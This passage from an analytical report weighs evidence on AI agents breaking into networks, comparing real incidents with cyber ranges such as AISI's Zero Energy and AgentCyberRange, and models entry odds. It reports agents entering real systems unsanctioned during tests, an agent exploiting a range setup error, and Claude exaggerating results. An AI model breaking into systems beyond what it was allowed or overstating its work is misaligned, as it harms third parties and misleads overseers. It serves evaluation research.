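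| Medicare agent | 1 agency | At least 2 agencies | Too few to say |
| XBOW | 433 flaws fixed or past first review | Nearly 1,060 reports | 41% of reports |
| ARTEMIS | 9 valid findings | 11 findings | 82% of findings |

The percentages for XBOW and ARTEMIS are high because they are based on reports, and an agent doesn't report a system where it finds nothing. ARTEMIS's nine valid findings came from a network of about 8,000 hosts. The figures for GTG-1002 and the credit card thefts are closer to the chance of getting into a chosen organisation, but people picked the targets and may have favoured those that looked weak.

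Companies that publish these cases often benefit from the attention. XBOW sells the tester whose results it reported, and Anthropic uses the GTG-1002 case to argue that defenders should adopt AI. A security company would also get little attention for announcing that an agent had failed to break in. Published cases therefore probably make agents look more successful than they are.

Other gaps in the evidence could make agents look less successful than they are. Researchers learned about the Fortinet campaign because the attacker left plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, and the Mexican records and the OALABS sessions also came from servers that attackers had used. A more careful attacker might do better and leave no such evidence. OpenAI took almost two months to discover its own agent's break-in at Medicare, which it found by reviewing billions of past runs. Services Australia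 didn't know until OpenAI told it.

Broader samples are less biased towards striking cases, but they don't measure success either. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and recorded 13,873 actions. The actions covered all 14 categories in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, including initial access. So people do use Claude to try to break in, as well as for what comes afterwards. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and some of the recorded actions may have failed.

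After four incidents in its own security tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that contained possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Dividing four by 9.2 million would give a misleading success rate, because a transcript could qualify just by containing a public web address, and most of the transcripts probably include no attempt to enter a real system.

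### Which exposures agents have used

The documented break-ins fall into five types. They differ in how much a person contributed, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Exposure | Where it happened | Who carried out the entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator console with a weak password | Fortinet firewalls | A person with AI-built tools | Attacker's own files |
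| Flaw in a public website | Medicare statistics | An agent alone | OpenAI's account, with the flaw confirmed by Services Australia |
| Flaw in a server at a chosen target | GTG-1002 | An agent, after a person approved | Anthropic's account only |
| Application open without a login | Modal's customer | An agent alone | OpenAI's account |
| Service with publicly visible credentials | At least four online services | An agent alone | OpenAI's account |

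Three of the five cases involved no software flaw. A count of systems with known CVEs would leave out their weak passwords, missing login and published credentials, and probably the Medicare flaw too.

GTG-1002 comes closest to the problem an agent would face if given only Pellam Tiles's name. Operators entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems before looking for a flaw. But Pellam has only five services to try, while a large technology company has many more, and a single weak one is enough. And the best way into Pellam is the accountant's reused password, which an agent couldn't find by scanning.

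None of these cases clearly shows an agent breaking into a company on its own through exposed remote desktop or an unpatched VPN gateway. Attackers without AI have used both for years, and agents can already guess passwords and adapt published attack code, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that agents can't break in this way.

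## Where do cyber ranges start the agent?

The UK AI Security Institute gives agents network access at the start of The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small company. It designed a harder range, Zero Energy, to make agents break into outward-facing machines first, but a setup error let them skip that stage. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, then reached its goal inside the network in all 12 runs. AgentCyberRange, a set of tests from Fudan University, includes tasks that give the agent only a web address at the start. On those tasks, the best agent in mid-2026 found an average of 16% of the flaws per attempt.

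### Four starting positions

Suppose a designer builds a copy of Pellam Tiles's network to test an agent. The perimeter is the border between the internet and the office network, where the firewall and VPN gateway sit. The designer could start the agent in any of these positions.

| Starting position | What the agent has at Pellam | What it can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the perimeter | An internet connection and the company's name or addresses | At most, the search for Pellam's addresses |
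| Attacker's machine inside the network | Its own computer on the office network, but no password | Breaking in through an exposed service |
| Compromised host | Control of the remote desktop server | The break-in and the takeover of a first machine |
| Valid account | The accountant's username and password | Guessing or stealing a password |

An agent that starts outside the network can be closer to its goal than one that starts inside. An agent on the internet with the accountant's password could log in to the remote desktop server at once, while an agent on the office network without a password would still have to find a weakness in one of the machines there.

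AISI built three of the ranges below. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fudan tests, which have one part for websites and another for networks.

| Range | Where the agent starts | Size | Planted flaws | Defenders | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange, websites | Outside, with a web address | 15 applications | Yes, and real ones | None described | GPT-5.5: 16% of flaws per attempt (June 2026) |
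| AgentCyberRange, networks | With the address of an entry machine | 8 networks, 156 machines | Yes | Antivirus or an AI defender in some | GPT-5.5: 32% success per attempt (June 2026) |
| The Last Ones | With network access | 32 steps | Yes | None | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs (May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | With network access | 7 steps | Yes | None | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs (May 2026) |
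| Zero Energy | With more internal access than AISI intended, but no login | 3 linked Windows environments | No | Automatic protection only | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs (November 2026) |

No range in the table starts the agent with a valid account. The closest is the easiest version of AgentCyberRange's network tasks, where the hints can include the location of leaked passwords. In the ARTEMIS test on a real university network, the agent could use the university's VPN.

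### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines, and work out how some software functions without the source code. It uses tools from Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish.

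AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, but AISI applies the results to weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also describes AISI's ranges as tests of what an agent can do after initial access. The initial reconnaissance is therefore a search of a network the agent can already reach, rather than the start of an attack from the internet.

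Some of the steps may still resemble an attack on an internet-facing service. Liu and colleagues say The Last Ones covers web exploitation, at least in part. An agent inside a network can attack a web application there much as it would attack a public website. But it doesn't have to work out which internet addresses belong to the company or get past the company's edge appliances. AISI's summary mentions no VPN gateway or firewall among the targets, so a completed run isn't evidence that the agent could break into one.

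Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so within about a month.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |

Three complete runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview finished in April, raised its average to 22. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete runs.

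The rise from three complete runs to six could be partly luck. Each test had only ten runs, so a model with an unchanged success rate of 45% could easily produce both results. Mythos Preview would probably complete more runs with more computing, because it was still making progress as it approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

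AISI warns that its ranges are easier than many real networks. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Pellam might not notice an intruder who tried hundreds of passwords on its file server, but a bank probably would.

Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, shows how an early obstacle can hide an agent's ability at later stages. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the part that uses ordinary office technology. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, the model had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

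### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a way through it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows environments, for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and security software looks for attacks on individual machines.

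The agent's goal was to get the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research environment. The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login for any company account. AISI intended the attack to go roughly as follows.

1. The agent breaks into one of the external hosts, the machines that an outsider can reach.
2. It uses that host to reach the protected internal services.
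3. It works its way to the research environment and gets the administrator's password hash.

A mistake in the router's settings let the agent skip the first stage. The agent could make its connections appear to come from inside the range, and the router let them through. The agent could then contact internal services directly, including the domain controllers, the servers that check staff logins. At Pellam, this would be like letting a stranger at home connect to the order database without the VPN, though the stranger would still have to get past the database's own login.

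The trick probably depended on the agent's machine being close to the router. On the public internet, replies to a connection with a forged source address normally go to that address, so an outsider usually can't complete the connection. One could still argue that the agents did break through the perimeter, since real companies also misconfigure routers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats the agents as having started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold.

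From that position, both Astra models reached the goal in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

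GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours given in the headline, about a third of its median time. GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as Thesis9 notes, AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

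Besides running existing attack tools, the two Astra models formed theories about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent with these skills might also find a new way in through an internet-facing service, but Zero Energy didn't require it to.

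Because of the setup error, AISI also doesn't know whether anyone can complete the range through the external hosts, as it had intended. Nobody deliberately built a route into the range, so before the test there was no guarantee that an agent could reach the goal at all. The Astra runs showed that an attacker who can contact the internal services can reach it.

Other conditions made the test easier or harder than an attack on a real company.

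| Condition | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier, because the model was less likely to refuse |
| No person or AI system responded to alerts | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Probably easier, because the goal was a password hash |
| The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Possibly easier |
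| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Either, because it had fewer ways in but less to search |
| The agent had no internet access | Harder, because it couldn't look anything up |

The protective Windows feature was off because it didn't work well on AISI's virtual machines. AISI thinks a larger budget, better agent software or a person steering the agent could improve the results. According to Thesis9, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits the models' general ability, but they might do worse against a company whose security team responded to the attack.

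In its system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level. One criterion is whether a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support the rating. But the agents could skip the external hosts, so the runs fully support that criterion only if an attack that begins with internal access counts as end to end.

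AISI plans to fix this in the next version of the range by separately testing agents that start outside the network and agents that start with a foothold. If everything else stays the same, the difference between the two success rates would show how much harder the task is when the agent has to break in first.

### AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange already tests agents from outside, though on websites rather than whole companies. The agent receives the address of a web application and has to find its hidden pages and flaws. The 15 applications are real software, such as WordPress, and contain 110 flaws. Of these, 56 were already public and 18 were undisclosed. The researchers added the other 36 in places an agent could reach only by using the application properly.

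In the network tasks, the agent receives the address of one entry machine and tries to take over as much of the network as it can. The researchers tested six combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts each. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did best in both parts.

| | Websites | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps allowed per task | 150 | 500 |
| What the score counts | Flaws exploited | Machines taken over |
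| Average attempt | 16% | 32% |
| Success in any of three attempts | 28% | 44% |
| With more detailed hints | 33% | 46% |

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that breaking in is twice as hard as spreading through a network. An intruder needs only one suitable flaw to get in, while a full website score requires finding all 110. Over its three attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 flaws across 12 of the 15 applications (80%).

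If some applications had only flaws like the GlobalProtect one XBOW found, which didn't give an attacker control of the machine, then fewer than 80% of the applications would have let GPT-5.5 into a network. Every application also had at least three flaws that the researchers knew about, whereas Pellam's website has no published flaws and might have none for an agent to find.

The agents most often failed because they didn't explore the websites thoroughly enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling the agents which pages had flaws raised one system's success rate by 22 percentage points. An outsider attacking a real company has even more to search, because they must first find the company's websites.

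The score for the network part also appears to include breaking into the first machine, at least in some networks. Liu and colleagues call this part "post-exploitation", which means what an attacker does after getting a foothold. But in the hardest version the agent starts with an address, not control of the machine there, and in one network the intended attack begins with a flaw in Confluence, a program for company wikis.

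Once inside, the agents often failed to use what they had gained. In the Confluence example, they took over the wiki server but didn't search the wiki systematically for passwords, which would have led them to the company's program code and another flaw. They also spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, which make up 113 of the 156.

Some of these networks have active defenses, unlike those in The Last Ones. Antivirus software removes suspicious programs, and in selected networks an AI defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. When antivirus software deleted a program that had given an agent control of a machine, the agent could alter the program and quickly regain control. But the agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots and log warnings that a real security team might have noticed.

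The AgentCyberRange scores probably understate what the best agents of December 2026 can do. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed Zero Energy. Both Astra models completed it every time. Nobody has published AgentCyberRange scores for either Astra model, so the size of the improvement on tasks that start outside the network is unknown.

### Why one model can score 94% and zero

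The starting position is only one of the things that make a range easy or hard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% in Irregular's network attack simulation. The same model never completed Zero Energy. An average over several scenarios includes the easier ones, while an agent can score zero on a single hard range even if it gets most of the way through.

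GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in Irregular's simulation, so that test can no longer distinguish it from a better model. It scored only 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (51%). This weakness would have mattered little in Zero Energy, where nobody was watching.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI saw it take over a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings could be right, because the organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy was well protected in many ways, but it had a router error and one of the usual Windows protections was off.

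### Why designers start the agent inside

Ranges are expensive to build, even without a realistic perimeter. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. Running it was cheap by comparison, since 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. A convincing outside start for a large company would also need cloud systems, forgotten machines and unrelated companies' addresses for the agent to rule out. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests with active defenders are significantly more complex and expensive to construct, but they consider such realism necessary.

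Designers also learn more from each run when the agent starts inside the network. If an agent gets past the perimeter in one run out of five, ten runs would show what it does next only about twice. Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower had this problem, because the model got stuck before the industrial part that AISI most wanted to test. Starting the agent past the obstacle solves this, but the result then can't show whether the agent would have overcome it.

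Designers want to repeat a test under the same conditions, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model. SpecterOps, a security company that helped build AISI's ranges, advertises environments with fixed boundaries, known routes to the goal and many copies running at once in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*. AISI seems to have run several copies of Zero Energy at once. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, but 12 consecutive runs of 15.4 hours would take almost eight days.

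Real internet-facing systems change too often for repeatable tests, which is a reason to keep cyber ranges off the live internet. A range can still start the agent outside the network. AgentCyberRange does this for its website tasks and resets the applications after every run.

The same is true of legal safety. An agent looking for a company's exposed services on the real internet could easily attack somebody else's machine, and whoever runs the test might be breaking the law. Agents in AISI's July 2026 test runs did take unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Zero Energy had no internet connection. A sealed range could still include a simulated internet, but testing the whole search from a company's name would also require imitations of Shodan, the address registers and the public certificate logs.

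Security teams also start tests inside the network for a reason that has little to do with the difficulty of building a range. Many of them assume that an intruder will eventually get in, perhaps through a stolen password or an unpublished flaw, so they test how far the intruder could go and how soon anyone would notice. If Pellam wants to know whether its order database would be safe if someone stole the accountant's password, the sensible test is to give the tester that password, because waiting for the tester to guess it would test how guessable the password is instead.

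## What does real exposure imply for results that begin with a foothold?

A range that starts an agent inside a network estimates the agent's chance of reaching a goal after a break-in, but not its chance of breaking in. Leaving out the break-in matters little for an attacker who will accept any victim, because trying a million exposed systems once each, with one success per thousand tries, would produce a thousand footholds. It matters much more for an attacker who wants to get into one well-run company. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, but it did not accept that they could reliably compromise any hardened network.

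### Two chances multiplied together

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of two others:

P(objective) = P(entry) × P(objective given entry)

P(entry) is the chance that the attacker gains any foothold. P(objective given entry) is the chance that an attacker with a foothold reaches the goal. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting into Pellam Tiles and, once in, a 90% chance of reaching the order database. Its overall chance is 9%, but a test on a range that started it on the office network would give a result of 90%. Doubling its chance of getting in would raise its overall chance to 18%, while making it perfect at everything after entry would raise it only to 10%.

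GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy, which start inside the network. Most of the remaining uncertainty about its overall chance of success against such a network is therefore about whether it can get in, and more runs that start inside would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

An estimate from a range also applies only to networks like that range. Zero Energy had no cloud login service, and AISI itself called a network without cloud systems unusual today. Zorz notes that it also had no clutter from old systems, which could give an intruder shortcuts or waste its time. An intruder's chances also depend on where the foothold is. An intruder on Pellam's remote desktop server may be close to the order database, while one on the forgotten test machine has no connection to the office.

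In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split attacks into more steps. Their nine models cover attacks ranging from phishing to state espionage, and in each one the attacker has to succeed at every step. Human experts and AI models playing the part of experts estimated how much AI would help. The results suggest that AI helps most with three of the 14 ATT&CK categories, including initial access. If so, a cyber range that starts the AI inside the network leaves out a step where AI makes an especially large difference. However, Murray and colleagues found a lot of variation within each category and advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

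*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) separates the chance that an attacker succeeds with a model's help from the chance that the attacker can get that help. The Zero Energy results apply only to attackers who can get it, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Real attackers may soon be able to. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC thinks open models, which people can run without a company's safeguards, will probably reach comparable cyber ability during 2027.

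### An attacker who accepts any victim

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent works through a list of exposed systems running the same product, and each rate applies only to the systems left in the row above.

| Stage | Rate | Systems left |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | – | 1,000,000 |
| Contain the flaw | 5% | 50,000 |
| Exploitable as the owner has set them up | 20% | 10,000 |
| Agent gets in | 10% | 1,000 |
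| Lead to something valuable | 10% | 100 |

The agent gets into only 0.1% of the exposed systems, but that gives it 1,000 footholds. If false alarms had made the flaw look ten times more common than it is, the agent would still get 100. The real attacks on cPanel got into a far larger share of systems, since about 1.5% of all cPanel servers were attacking other machines within two days.

Human attackers are usually short of time rather than targets. Murray and colleagues estimate that a ransomware group of about ten people makes some 200 attempts a year without AI, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. They count an attempt as starting once the group has picked a vulnerable application. In the example, 2% of attempts on flawed systems succeed, so 200 attempts would give the group four footholds a year and a valuable one every two and a half years. At that rate, trying all 50,000 flawed systems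 would take 250 years.

Many copies of an agent working at once could get through the list much faster, so an agent no better than a person at breaking in could still cause many more break-ins. The person who used AI-built tools to enter more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in under six weeks didn't need to be especially skilled.

### An attacker who wants one company

Now suppose the attacker has chosen a company that offers *n* usable chances of entry. A usable chance is anything that might work, such as a service with a possible flaw or a reused password. If each has probability *q* of success, each fails with probability 1 − *q*. If the chances are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so:

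P(entry) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an invented *q* of 2%, the size of the company makes a great difference.

| Usable chances | P(entry) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

An attacker's chances at the same company are rarely independent, so a large company is less likely to be breached than its number of exposed systems would suggest. Suppose an attacker has 50 chances, each with a 2% probability of success. If they were independent, P(entry) would be 64%. But if they are 50 identical VPN gateways that one team updates on the same day, either all of them have the flaw or none do, so the attacker effectively has one chance and P(entry) is 2%. If the company instead has ten different products with five identical copies of each, P(entry) is 18%.

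Patching habits have a similar effect. In the next table, the average *q* is still 2% and every company still has 50 chances, but some companies are well run and others are poorly run. These numbers are also invented.

| | Share of companies | *q* | P(entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 80% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Poorly run | 20% | 9.6% | 99% |
| All companies | 100% | 2% on average | 24% |

Applying the average *q* to every company would give 64%, which is far too high for the well-run companies and too low for the poorly run ones.

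Results from AgentCyberRange show the same problem in real data. GPT-5.5 found 16% of the website flaws per attempt on average. If its attempts had been independent and every flaw equally hard to find, three attempts together would have found about 41%, but they found 28%. Liu and colleagues report that 17 of the 31 flaws GPT-5.5 found turned up in at least two attempts, so the agent kept finding the easier ones and missing the harder ones.

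Making more than one attempt still helped. In one of the network tasks, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a message server with a standard attack tool, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own attack code.

Shared products matter less to the average result for an attacker who accepts any victim. The expected number of footholds in the example is 1,000 whether or not the systems share their weaknesses. With shared weaknesses, though, the attacker may get almost nothing for months and then thousands of footholds in the week somebody publishes a flaw in a popular product.

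### The argument that a foothold is easy to get

Researchers who study defences often deliberately skip the break-in. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which trains an automated network defender, assumes that the intruder has already got in through phishing, a flaw in a public-facing system or a stolen password. This assumption suits the training because the defender only has work to do once an intruder is inside.

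Governments give similar advice. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, tells organisations to assume they will be compromised, because AI helps attackers find flaws and leaves owners less time to patch. This is a rule for planning, not an estimate of P(entry). If Pellam had a 5% chance of a break-in, it would still be sensible to prepare for one, but a forecaster who treated that 5% as a certainty would overstate the chance of a successful attack twentyfold. The guidance also recommends reducing internet exposure, which would be pointless if a break-in were certain anyway.

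Better support comes from the many ways into a network that scanning services don't count. Murray and colleagues cite a Sophos survey of ransomware victims with 100 to 250 employees. Stolen or guessed credentials were the cause in 30% of cases and an exploited flaw in 29%, so about seven in ten attacks started with something other than a software flaw. Attackers can also buy access. In one of the nine models they buy stolen credentials, and another covers criminals who use phishing and password-stealing malware to collect access to sell. An estimate of P(entry) based only on exposed flaws is therefore too low for an attacker willing to use these other routes.

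Recent incidents also suggest that weak targets are plentiful. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It said none of the weaknesses were new and attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But these accounts omit most of the targets that kept the agents out, because organisations report the attacks that cause incidents.

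### The argument that the foothold is a real obstacle

Liu and colleagues object that many tests of AI agents don't require the agent to go from finding an exposed service to taking over several machines. They write that even tests of website attacks often begin with a service already known to be vulnerable.

Large exposure totals don't answer the objection. They include dead entries and software that has already been patched, and many of the systems belong to households, small firms or people renting a server. A million vulnerable home routers would do little to directly help an intruder who wants one particular bank's files. Even accurate totals would mostly describe poorly run networks, and the invented figures above show that the average chance of entry can be far from the chance of entering a well-run network.

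The easiest systems to enter may also be the least useful. In the first example, 10% of the systems the agent entered led to something valuable. If owners protect their valuable systems better than the rest, that share might be only 2%, and the 1,000 footholds would yield 20 valuable victims instead of 100. An agent could waste a lot of effort on the other 980, as agents in AgentCyberRange did on machines with no exploitable weakness.

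Some criminals do find small companies worth attacking, though. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the average ransomware victim in late 2023 had 231 employees, and that 70% of the companies attacked had revenue below $100 million. The ransomware group LockBit and its partners took $91 million from about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, or roughly $53,000 per attack. Such a criminal could make money from Pellam. Exposure is skewed towards smaller networks, but this is a much better reason to doubt that the totals matter for espionage than for extortion.

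In early November, experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws that AI was helping to find, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). One might expect capable agents to have caused a surge in attacks already if getting in were as easy as the totals suggest. The NCSC reported a marked rise three weeks later, but the two accounts are compatible if many attackers were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The lack of a surge is weak evidence about the newest models, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it later did so with safeguards.

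The UK's NCSC took a position between the two arguments in its 1 December response to the Zero Energy results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh. KBY Technologies quotes the agency's warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thinks the networks most likely to be breached are those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic security measures, or the more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework. It also thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

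The NCSC's first recommendation is to take systems off the internet where possible and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". That advice makes sense only if the probability of entry is high enough to worry about and owners can lower it. The agency gives no figure for the proportion of networks at risk.

The disagreement is largely about which attacker to consider. A cyber range that starts the agent inside the network skips little of the difficulty for criminals with capable agents who would accept any victim, but much of it for those targeting a particular company that patches quickly, exposes little and protects its passwords.

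### How to test the perimeter

AISI plans to compare agents that start outside a network with agents that start from a foothold inside it. The comparison will cover only one network, so it can't show how many real companies an agent could break into. A better test would use scan data to recreate the perimeters of many organisations.

The designers of a test range might pick 100 organisations at random, with a fixed number from each size band, and copy the products, versions and number of services that each exposes. Picking machines at random instead would fill much of the sample with home routers and rented servers. The designers would have to invent new names and keep the copies secret, because the range would otherwise reveal real organisations' weaknesses.

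The banners that scans collect don't show whether an owner has repaired an old version, so the designers would need audits from willing owners to decide how many old-looking systems to patch in the test. They would also need separate evidence on reused passwords and second-factor logins. The patched systems should run real software, because an agent might find an unknown flaw. In AgentCyberRange, agents found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI.

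The test perimeter should also have defenses. *PACEbench* (2025) argues for testing agents against firewalls that inspect web requests, systems that detect or block intrusions, and honeypots. If a noisy scan got the agent's address blocked, the agent would have to choose its targets more carefully. Including addresses that belong to unrelated companies would show whether the agent attacks the wrong victim. Some perimeters should have no known way in, as may be true of some real companies, and the agent's failures there should still count in its entry rate.

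The agent could start with different amounts of help, as in AgentCyberRange:

1. The company's name only.
2. A list of the company's internet addresses.
3. A list of the services that contain flaws.

If an agent did badly when given the target organization's name but well when given its addresses, its main obstacle would be working out which addresses belong to the organization. If it still failed when given the list of flawed services, its problem would be exploiting them.

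A fair comparison of starting positions has to keep everything else the same. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests the effect of defenders this way, running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. A perimeter test could run the agent on each network twice, once from the internet and once from a foothold that the designers provide. Its results might look like these invented ones.

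| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Gets in from the internet | 12 of 100 networks |
| Reaches the goal after getting in by itself | 3 of those 12 |
| Reaches the goal from the foothold provided | 80 of 100 networks |

Multiplying the 12% entry rate by the 80% success rate from the provided foothold gives an expected success rate of about 10% from the internet, but the agent reaches the goal on only 3% of networks. This gap, which a single score for the whole attack would not show, would suggest that the footholds an agent can gain itself are worse than the one the designers chose, perhaps because many are on forgotten machines that aren't connected to anything else.

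The test needs many different perimeters. If an agent's true entry rate were 5%, it would get into none of ten networks about 60% of the time, but into none of 100 less than 1% of the time. Repeating the attack on one perimeter would be a poor substitute, because the agent would tend to find and miss the same weaknesses each time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000. The designers could save on construction by putting the same few internal networks behind many of the perimeters.

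The scoring shouldn't rely on what the agent reports, since agents can exaggerate, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign. In AgentCyberRange's network tasks, the agent has to leave a marker on each machine it takes over, and the scoring software checks that the marker is there. The same check on the first machine would show whether the agent had got in.

Even this test would underestimate P(entry) for attackers who use phishing or buy access. The designers could include some of those routes by giving the agent a simulated market in stolen passwords. An agent attacking the copy of Pellam might then buy the accountant's password and log in through the remote desktop server without exploiting a software flaw.
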